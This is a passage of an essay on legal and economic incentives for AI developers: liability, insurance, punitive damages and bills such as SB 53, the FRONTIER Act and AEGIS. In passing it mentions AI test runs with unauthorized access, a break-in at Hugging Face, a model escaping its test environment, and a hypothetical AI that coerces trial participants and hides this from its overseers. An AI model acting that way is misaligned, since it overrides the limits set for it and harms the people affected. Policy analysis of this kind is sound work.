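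A fairer comparison would need the same kind of search at every company and a count of the tests searched. Anthropic's first review found unauthorized access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but nobody can tell whether that rate is high or low without similar figures from its competitors. Irregular may be best placed to supply those figures, since it ran tests for all four companies. But companies will be reluctant to take part if they expect to be penalized for what the search finds.

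## Which way of judging gives developers better incentives?

Fear of a penalty can affect how hard a developer searches for incidents. The way outsiders judge its last release also affects how carefully it prepares the next one, so even a fair verdict can encourage bad decisions. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*, which arises when people can be careless at someone else's expense because that person can't see how careful they are.

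### How much a penalty should depend on the outcome

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out how to pay someone whose effort is hidden. In one of his examples, a repairman maintains a machine. More effort tends to make the machine run longer, but luck matters too. The owner sees how long the machine ran (*x*) and perhaps some other information (*y*), but not the repairman's effort (*a*). If the owner could check the effort and didn't mind risk, the best arrangement would be a fixed wage in return for an agreed amount of work. Since the owner can't check it, the pay has to vary. Bonuses and penalties should then be proportional to

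*f*ₐ(*x*, *y*, *a*) / *f*(*x*, *y*, *a*),

after an adjustment for how much the repairman dislikes risk. Here *f* is the probability of what the owner saw if the repairman worked as hard as agreed, and *f*ₐ is the rate at which that probability rises with extra effort. The ratio is positive for results that effort makes more likely, negative for results that effort makes less likely, and zero when the result has nothing to do with effort.

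A penalty should therefore depend on an outcome only as far as it gives the owner new information about effort. Suppose the machine can also break because of a part the repairman doesn't maintain. If the owner can tell which part failed, the repairman should earn more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control. Any new information about effort is also worth using, however unreliable, if it costs nothing to collect. Economists call this the informativeness principle, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes its influence on research about executive pay, insurance and regulation.

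For the careful and careless developers, there are only two levels of care, so the ratio in the formula becomes 1 minus how many times as likely the outcome is under the careless policy as under the careful one. For a catastrophe that is 1 − 100 = −99, and for a safe release it is about 0.0099. If outsiders can see only outcomes, the penalty for a catastrophe should therefore be about 10,000 times as large as the reward for a safe release. If they can see the policy, they should penalize the careless policy and ignore the outcome.

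*Don’t punish yourself for bad luck*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that if the threat of a penalty works, everyone is careful and only the unlucky are penalized. The owner may know this, but if people expected the owner to waive the penalty on those grounds, they would no longer have a reason to be careful.

Punishing bad luck also reduces welfare. With the numbers in Holmstrom's example, the repairman works only half as hard as he would if the owner could see his effort, and a measure of their combined welfare falls by a quarter. Tying his pay more closely to the machine's performance would make him work harder, but it would also expose him to more luck, and he would want extra pay for bearing it.

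This cost disappears if the agent doesn't mind risk, because the agent can then bear every gain and loss. Large companies may be nearly indifferent to risk, since their owners can spread their money over many investments. If such a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, and was able to, it would have the right incentives even if nobody inspected its conduct.

### Why outcomes are useful

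Outsiders can judge a developer's conduct only if they know what good conduct is. A developer makes thousands of decisions about training, testing and monitoring, and a regulator can't estimate how much risk each one adds. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has to make those estimates itself, using knowledge that outsiders lack.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks this matters especially for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Under negligence, a developer that has taken all the standard precautions usually owes nothing, even if those precautions are inadequate. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares the developer to a driver who hits someone. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to ask whether its own activity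 is worth the risk, and to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet.

Courts also tend to measure reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this can give an industry a reason to keep its own standards low. If one insurer covered every company, for example, it might avoid paying for safety research that would make courts expect more from all of them.

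Whichever standard we choose, we have to apply it to winners and losers alike. Suppose a manager can earn the company $10 million for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of gaining $100 million and losing $150 million. The manager receives 1% of any profit and bears none of the losses. The safe choice pays the manager $100,000, while the gamble pays the manager $500,000 on average but loses the company $25 million on average. The board could prevent this by making the manager share the losses, or by refusing to reward bad bets that happen to succeed. But if it rewards winners for their results and excuses losers because "the odds looked good", it encourages managers to take bad gambles.

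Rare disasters make the problem worse. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue that people who collect gains without bearing losses, and whom others judge by past performance, will hide risks in events too rare to show up in their record. They propose that anyone who might harm others must share in the harm. They admire Hammurabi's rule that a builder be put to death if a house he built collapses and kills its owner. Their reason is that a builder knows far more about the foundations than any inspector.

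This is a good argument for penalizing disasters, but it also shows the danger of rewarding clean records. The careless developer would usually collect a bonus for 20 releases without a catastrophe. Taleb and Sandis also value penalties for removing bad risk-takers, but removing them after a catastrophe may be too late.

Outcomes can also help regulators decide whose conduct to examine. Shavell (2011) argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that checking conduct only after harm costs less than checking everyone, so each examination can be more thorough. If the careful and careless developers each made 10,000 releases, investigators would have about 101 catastrophes to examine instead of 20,000 releases. They could then penalize a developer only if it had been careless. But an investigation that begins after a catastrophe is too late to prevent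 the harm. Investigating every near miss as well would add about 1,000 investigations, based on the figures used earlier, but most of them would begin before anyone had died.

### When the harm is too large to pay for

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion plans a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. A $3 billion precaution would remove the risk.

| Average cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
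|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone else | $10 billion | $0 |
| Damages the firm pays | $1 billion | $0 |
| Precaution | $0 | $3 billion |
| Total for the firm | $1 billion | $3 billion |

The precaution prevents $10 billion of expected harm, but it saves the firm only $1 billion in expected damages, because the firm can't lose more than it has. A firm that cares only about money will skip it. The firm would have to be worth more than $3 trillion for the precaution to pay for itself.

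In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) argues that people and companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and also take up activities they should avoid. For example, a utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it wouldn't have to pay most of them.

Shavell shows that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the firm could instead buy an $800 million safeguard that halves the risk. Under strict liability, the safeguard lowers expected damages from $1 billion to $500 million, so it isn't worth buying. Under negligence, if courts regard the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it frees the firm from liability, which saves the firm the full $1 billion. Judging conduct therefore gets more precaution from the same limited threat of damages, provided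 that the court knows which safeguards to require. The firm still wouldn't buy the $3 billion precaution under either rule.

A regulator can require a precaution whether or not the firm could pay for a disaster. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. For AI catastrophes, developers' greater knowledge of their own models favors liability. Their inability to pay strongly favors regulation, and so does the chance that nobody could sue after a sufficiently bad disaster. Liability may be cheaper to run because courts act only after harm, but that saving is small compared with a $10 trillion disaster.

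Developers can be judged by both their policies and the outcomes. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining liability with regulation is generally best, because regulators lack information and liability can't make companies pay for all the harm they cause.

The larger the harm, the more AI companies have this problem. Trout considers a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly have paid that much, many start-ups probably couldn't have, and OpenAI's position was uncertain. But a catastrophe could cost far more, and no company could pay for $10 trillion of harm.

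Trout doubts that a lack of money is the main problem. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for customers matters more to them. That may be right, but holding cash for an unlikely accident is very different from expecting to pay an average of $10 billion for every release.

### Charging for catastrophes before they happen

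Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants courts to make developers pay for catastrophic risks while they still have the money. His proposal combines strict liability with *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Courts would award punitive damages after smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in harm on average. That is $2 billion in expected harm, so the court awards each injured participant another $20 million.

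The $2 billion award gives the right incentive only if a deployment like this is certain to lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten such deployments did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be ten times as large. How well the proposal works therefore depends on how often smaller incidents happen. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 smaller incidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are only ten, punitive damages probably can't deter the most extreme risks.

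If each of the trillion-dollar firm's releases has a 1 in 10 chance of a warning shot, a $100 billion award for each warning shot adds $10 billion in expected damages per release. The firm can pay such an award, and it will buy the $3 billion precaution if the precaution also prevents the warning shots. But if a warning shot is as rare as the catastrophe, even an award that takes everything the firm has adds only $1 billion. The firm's total expected damages are then $2 billion, so it skips the precaution.

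A company might also prevent the smaller incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train a model not to commit minor fraud but do nothing about what the model might do with much more power. Weil accepted this objection in a discussion of his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), and answered that punitive damages should depend on how far the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible, but courts would then have another difficult quantity to estimate.

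The 0.2% is hard to estimate. If estimates ranged from 0.002% to 2%, as widely as those for the Space Shuttle, the punitive damages in the clinical trial case could be anywhere from $20 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. But the jury has also seen people get hurt, and the experiments on hindsight bias suggest that this will raise its estimate. A consistent bias would distort a company's decisions more than random errors would, because a company that doesn't mind risk cares about the average award.

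Awards that are too high could stop useful releases. Weil argues that strict liability discourages a release only when its risks exceed its benefits, but a developer compares the risks with its own profits. If a medical model would bring the public $15 billion in benefits, cause $10 billion in expected harm and earn its developer $5 billion, full liability would keep it off the market. Weil would subsidize the benefits directly instead of excusing companies from liability for the harm. That could work if governments are better at identifying valuable research than at estimating risks.

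Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could greatly increase the cost of insurance for the people it is supposed to protect. Even if it made AI safer, they would be worse off if the extra safety was worth less to them than the extra cost. This objection is most convincing for ordinary injuries to customers, who pay for a company's insurance through its prices, and weaker for catastrophes that could kill people who never bought the product.

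### Compulsory insurance

A developer that expects no warning shots, or underestimates the danger, may ignore the threat of damages. Weil would therefore require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. An insurer would have to agree to cover the risk before a release, and the developer would pay for that coverage immediately. But insurance can't replace liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. A company that will never owe damages costs its insurer nothing, so the insurer has no reason to demand safeguards.

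The insurer is also an outsider and faces the same problem as the machine's owner. Shavell (2005) concludes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe their care and less careful if they can't. In his earlier paper, he explains why with the example of a utility that has $200 million in assets and must buy $1 billion of coverage. The utility would at least risk its own money if it were uninsured, but once insured it may save on staff training that the insurer can't check.

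A $20 billion insurance policy would also be too small to make a developer pay for the whole risk, since it would cover only 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. At a 1 in 1,000 risk, the fair price for that policy is $20 million, so even a perfectly informed insurer could offer a discount of only $20 million for a $3 billion precaution. Insurance could still be useful if insurers refused to cover companies with poor safeguards and the law prevented those companies from releasing models.

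Many insurers are avoiding AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of coverage. According to CSIS, insurers are avoiding AI mainly because they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist.

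CSIS proposes having independent organizations verify safeguards and creating a database of incidents modeled on aviation's confidential reporting system. The database could conflict with Weil's proposal, since companies will be reluctant to report incidents that might cost them billions in punitive damages. American aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by waiving some penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

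Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, preferably from a single specialized insurer that the developers own together. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some compulsory coverage, is owned by investors instead, but it shows how closely a specialized insurer can examine its customers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges less for safer ones. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because only the developer's own money would back the policy.

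It is uncertain whether insurers could price these risks. Trout finds that they have done fairly well with dangers they had identified, such as nuclear accidents, even when data were scarce, but badly with dangers they hadn't thought of, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some AI catastrophes would probably also be ones insurers hadn't thought of.

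Governments could cover the losses that private insurers can't. CSIS suggests preparing a federal program like the one for nuclear power, which limits what plant operators have to pay. Weil opposes that model for AI because a limit on liability would remove developers' reason to worry about the worst outcomes. Trout suggests the government could charge developers for the coverage according to their risk. For risks of extinction, the charge would work as a tax, since nobody would be left to make a claim. In the earlier example, the firm would buy the $3 billion precaution to avoid a $10 billion charge due before the release. But the government could set that charge only if it could estimate the risk and check the precaution by then.

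## How does the law divide its attention between conduct and harm?

So far, lawmakers have not made developers pay in advance for catastrophic risks. They rely mostly on older legal tools. Some of these require carelessness, some require harm, and some require both. The table shows how each tool applies to the careful and careless developers, assuming a court knows which policy each one followed.

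| Legal tool | What it requires | Careful developer, catastrophe | Careless developer, no catastrophe | Careless developer, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Poor care and harm | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Strict liability | Harm | Liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Endangerment laws and safety rules | Dangerous conduct | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty |

If each developer made 10,000 releases, negligence law would apply to about 100 of them and strict liability to about 101. A rule against the careless policy would apply to all 10,000 of the careless developer's releases.

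### Poor care, harm or both

Someone who sues a company for *negligence* generally has to prove that the company had a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that the claimant suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the failure caused the injury. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that Aaron Rieke, a former federal official, listed these four requirements at a congressional panel on AI agents.

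In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of a reasonable precaution as a formula. The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under the formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the harm. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually define *P* as how much the precaution would lower the probability of harm.

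Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in damage. A safeguard that cut the careless developer's risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would prevent 0.0099 × $100 billion = $990 million of expected harm. If it costs $200 million, skipping it is negligent. For the careful developer, one more test that halved the remaining risk would prevent only $5 million of expected harm. If that test costs $50 million, skipping it isn't negligent, even if the test would have prevented a catastrophe that later happens. Under the formula, negligence depends on the harm that could be expected when the developer acted, and the actual harm only gives somebody a reason to sue.

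The need to prove causation lets some careless companies escape liability. The otherwise careful developer that skipped a routine test raised its risk from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000. If its release ends in catastrophe and nobody can tell what went wrong, the chance that the skipped test made the difference is only 1 in 11, and a claimant normally has to show that it probably did. For the careless developer, the chance that its extra risk made the difference is 99%.

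Under *strict liability*, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts traditionally apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and it is uncertain whether they would extend it to AI development. They also apply a version of it to defective products. But in many states a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, so courts still have to answer much of the question of whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

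Criminal law can punish people for creating a risk even if nobody is harmed. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, makes it a crime to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Managers who sincerely believe that their 1 in 100 risk is 1 in 10,000 may not be reckless, although they could still be negligent if their evidence should have alerted them to the real risk. Safety regulators can often penalize a violation without proving that it hurt anyone or that the violator had a guilty mind. An airline that skips a required inspection breaks the rule even if the plane lands safely.

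### How courts guard against hindsight

Jurors in a negligence case have to estimate a risk as it stood before the harm, knowing that the harm happened. Judges can tell them to ignore this knowledge, but that may not help much. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who considered the question beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who considered it after a flood called the decision not to pay negligent, and a warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

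Courts also limit what jurors hear. American federal courts don't let claimants use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent, partly because companies might otherwise put off making them. If someone sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, they couldn't use its tighter monitoring since then to prove that it had been careless. A judge can also split a trial so that jurors decide who was at fault before they hear how badly people were hurt. This works less well after a catastrophe that every juror has lived through, because they already know how bad the harm was.

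Company directors get stronger protection under the *business judgment rule*. American courts generally refuse to second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Courts are clearly judging by policy here, but the rule protects directors from their own shareholders, not a company from strangers it has harmed.

Strict liability avoids part of the problem, because jurors who don't have to decide whether the developer was careful can't get that decision wrong.

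### What current AI laws penalize

Two American state laws and two European ones show how differently lawmakers have combined these tools.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What creates a duty | What triggers a penalty or payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Training a very large model | Breaking the law's disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
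| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same | Much the same |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | A model's "systemic risk" | Intentional or negligent breach |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products sold after December 9, 2026 | Supplying a product, including software | Damage caused by a defect |

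SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic, which supported the bill, says this makes companies publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, with monetary penalties for breaking them. A company can be penalized even if nobody is hurt. However, the law mostly lets each company decide what to promise. A developer whose framework openly accepted a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe might comply, while a stricter company that missed one of its own tests could owe a fine. That gives companies a reason to make weak or vague commitments.

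The maximum fine is also small. Amendments cut it from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A company that cared only about these fines would not spend $200 million on the safeguard in the example above unless it expected many violations.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and the final version left out the ban. This fits a pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found among state bills up to June 2026, in which the most demanding bills failed and the ones that became law mirrored what the industry was already doing.

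The EU AI Act goes further because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, so a company that faithfully followed a reckless framework could still break the law. The European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The difference may be smaller in practice, though. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that the Commission will focus on whether companies that signed its code of practice are following it, and has offered those companies "increased trust".

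The Product Liability Directive, by contrast, applies only after damage. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, so breaking conduct rules can make a claim easier to win. Only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data. If an AI system caused banks to lose $100 billion, they would have to seek compensation under another law.

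The directive also considers what could be known beforehand. A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, though EU countries may remove this defense. It isn't clear whether the defense would help the careful developer, which knew that something might go wrong but could not find out what.

### Suing developers in the United States

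The Trump administration says it prefers to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than new rules. But few precedents settle how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who gave an AI agent its instructions.

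Several members of Congress want to fill this gap. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hugging Face is one example of a third party, since it had no contract with OpenAI covering the tests that led to the break-in. An older Senate proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, so developers could face claims over design flaws and missing warnings (FedScoop, *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*).

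A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would add criminal penalties for hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a test much like negligence, under which a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This test avoids a problem Keith's panelists raised, that ordinary criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind and nobody may have intended what the agent did.

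### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte took a different approach in the FRONTIER Act (2026), a House bill from July. It would require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, as California does, and would fine them up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed *independent verification organization* to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

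The bill's definition of "good enough" is unusually explicit. A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. This is close to an expected value test, but weaker than the Hand formula in one respect. Suppose a model would bring $15 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm, and a $3 billion precaution would remove the harm. The model passes the bill's test without the precaution because its benefits already exceed the expected harm, but a court using the Hand formula would call skipping the precaution negligent.

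Failing the test would not automatically lead to a fine either. The fines are for developers that withhold records, miss a reporting deadline or don't hire a verifier. A developer that received a bad assessment would have to explain what it planned to do, and the public would see a redacted version of the assessment. Later regulations could require more.

The federal bill is stricter about near misses than California's SB 53, which counts stolen model weights or a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical incident require no harm. On the essay's reading, a model that broke out of its test environment would count, which would cover much of what happened in the summer of 2026.

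The bill may change a good deal before a vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte once Democrats control Congress in January. The original would stop states from adding their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict.

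### The dispute over 50 deaths and $1 billion

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, became public in October 2026 after Politico obtained a copy. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could halt it.

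These thresholds limit only the power to halt a model, though they do leave out some serious dangers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocks them, remarking that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently aren't a problem. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the draft preserves state common law on liability, so the families of 49 victims could still sue. A judge could also act before anyone had died, since the thresholds apply to the harm a model threatens.

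Anthropic uses the same figures as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, and they are far below the million deaths in the running example. But those two texts count only harm from a single incident, so a model that killed ten people in each of 1,000 separate incidents would never reach their threshold.

Another criticism, made in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, is that letting AI companies pay the evaluators who look for these dangers creates a conflict of interest. The draft bars pay that depends on the results, but an evaluator may still want to be hired again. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) reports a better arrangement that Anthropic has offered California, in which companies would pay into a state-run fund and the state could assign evaluators by lottery or rotation.

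In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the draft would override some state laws without offering enough in return. Anthropic has long said that Congress should override state laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and Mowshowitz doesn't think the draft is one. Cimino replies that Anthropic will revise that part, and that its aim is to let a court block any model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards.

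The word "imminent" may matter more than either number. The careless developer's release carries 10,000 expected deaths but has a 99% chance of causing no harm. A judge who took "imminent" to mean "likely" would let the release go ahead, and might block a model that was almost certain to kill 51 people. The published descriptions of the draft give a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. If the law is meant to prevent rare catastrophes, it should say that a small chance of an enormous harm can be enough to block a release.

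Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from political pressure, and Anthropic has some reason to want that protection. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that in June the administration ordered the company to restrict foreign access to two of its models, and later lifted the order. But a hearing takes time. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the commerce secretary suspend a model immediately for up to 45 days, and the company would normally have to wait for a final order before going to court. A wrongful 45-day suspension costs money, while a delay of a few days could be disastrous if the danger is real. That favors letting the secretary act first, provided a court can review the order soon afterward.

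### The White House Accord

The only new federal arrangement in place is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). TechSpot describes the accord as "morally binding" and says it relies largely on companies policing themselves.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know what the standards require.

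The accord covers conduct whether or not harm has occurred, but it has no penalties of its own. A company that broke its commitments might still face some legal risk. Rieke told the congressional panel that the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices could apply to companies using AI, and a false public claim about safety audits seems like something the ban could cover.

### Safe harbors

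A *safe harbor* shields a company from liability if it followed an approved policy. It is the clearest legal form of judging by policy because it protects the company even after a disaster. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business whose security program reasonably follows a recognized framework has a defense if customers sue it for failing to protect their data. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given AI developers a similar defense against many injury claims if a state-approved private organization had certified the model.

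The FRONTIER Act contains a safe harbor for verifiers instead of developers. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, and even then a verifier that followed the rules would be protected. Without this protection, few firms might accept the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the protection also gives verifiers less reason to look hard for problems, so their diligence depends almost entirely on the government's willingness to revoke their licenses.

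The best argument for shielding developers is that it protects careful ones from being judged in hindsight. Officials approve the policy before anyone knows the outcome, and jurors then decide only whether the company followed it. That is easier than deciding whether 1 in 10,000 was a reasonable estimate, especially after a million deaths. A safe harbor also lets companies know how much care is enough, and it can lead them to accept inspections they would otherwise resist.

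Under a safe harbor, companies lose a reason to do more than the approved policy requires. Suppose the careful developer discovers a $2 million test that would halve its risk and so prevent $5 million of expected harm. Strict liability gives it a reason to run the test if it can pay for the harm it causes. Negligence law does too, if a court would learn that the test was available. Under a safe harbor that doesn't include the test, running it saves the developer nothing in damages.

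Courts have long resisted giving companies this much protection. In 1932, Hand's court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new safety devices. American courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations the same way, as evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it. But breaking a safety regulation is often enough to establish negligence.

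That caution makes sense for AI, which officials understand much less well than tugboats. If they approved a policy that really carried a 1 in 100 risk, the safe harbor would protect careless developers, and every company that adopted the policy could fail in the same way. A weaker safe harbor would let jurors presume that a compliant developer was careful, but allow victims to prove otherwise. It could also deny protection to any company that learned of a new danger and kept quiet.

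Victims of a careful developer would still get nothing under either version. American law deals with this problem for vaccines. Since 1988, people injured by many common vaccines have been able to claim from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose, and in return manufacturers have broad protection from lawsuits. A similar fund for AI could compensate people without proof of carelessness. It would suit a few hundred injuries a year much better than a single $100 billion loss, which could empty the fund before most victims had filed a claim.

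## How can a developer's policy be judged before anything goes wrong?

Before officials can approve a developer's policy, they have to know what the policy is. It could be the text the company publishes, the rules its staff follow day to day, or what the company would do if following those rules became very expensive. Laws that hold a company to its own framework rely on the published text, which everyone can read.

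A developer can depart from its written policy without intending to. Anthropic promises to run *classifiers*, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. But from May 2025 to April 2026 they weren't working on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that about 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations on those platforms. A setting intended only for employees had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the company's monitoring didn't detect the problem. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear sign of malicious use, but said that other unknown problems now seemed more likely.

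A policy covers situations that may never arise, so what a company would do under pressure matters most but is hardest to observe. One clue is who can overrule the safety staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The index also finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, argues that people should look beyond specific rules to company culture. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Robinson in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, adds that determined people can get around any set of rules. Past decisions are probably the best evidence. OpenAI's choice to keep testing after the June 2026 security alert revealed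 more about its policy than its framework did.

### How the description changes the verdict

People can agree on what a company did and still describe its policy differently. Suppose the careful developer's model refuses, in every language the staff tested, to help make a pathogen, but it helps a user who asks in Hungarian, and a million people die. Suppose also that this is the only catastrophe in 10,000 releases by companies with the same procedures.

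| Description of the policy | Releases that fit it | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model after the standard safety tests | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Releasing a model without testing it in every major language | 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Releasing a model that will help make a pathogen if someone asks in Hungarian | 1 | Certain |

All three descriptions are true, so the victims' lawyers can use the narrowest and say that the disaster was bound to happen, while the developer's lawyers can use the broadest and call it bad luck. Philosophers who study knowledge have a similar difficulty, called the *generality problem*. Whether someone formed a belief reliably can depend on whether we call the method "looking" or "looking at a distant bird at dusk".

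A careless developer can also make its risk look lower by describing its policy broadly. Suppose careful developers make 99% of releases, careless ones make 1%, and the average risk is about 1 in 5,000. A careless developer that describes its policy as "releasing AI models" can quote that average, though its own risk is 1 in 100.

If we judge a policy by the evidence available at the time, we can rule out the Hungarian description, because nobody knew about the flaw. But we still can't settle whether the risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 200. The staff knew which languages they had skipped but may have had no reason to think it mattered. After a million deaths, hindsight makes it very hard to judge fairly whether they had a reason.

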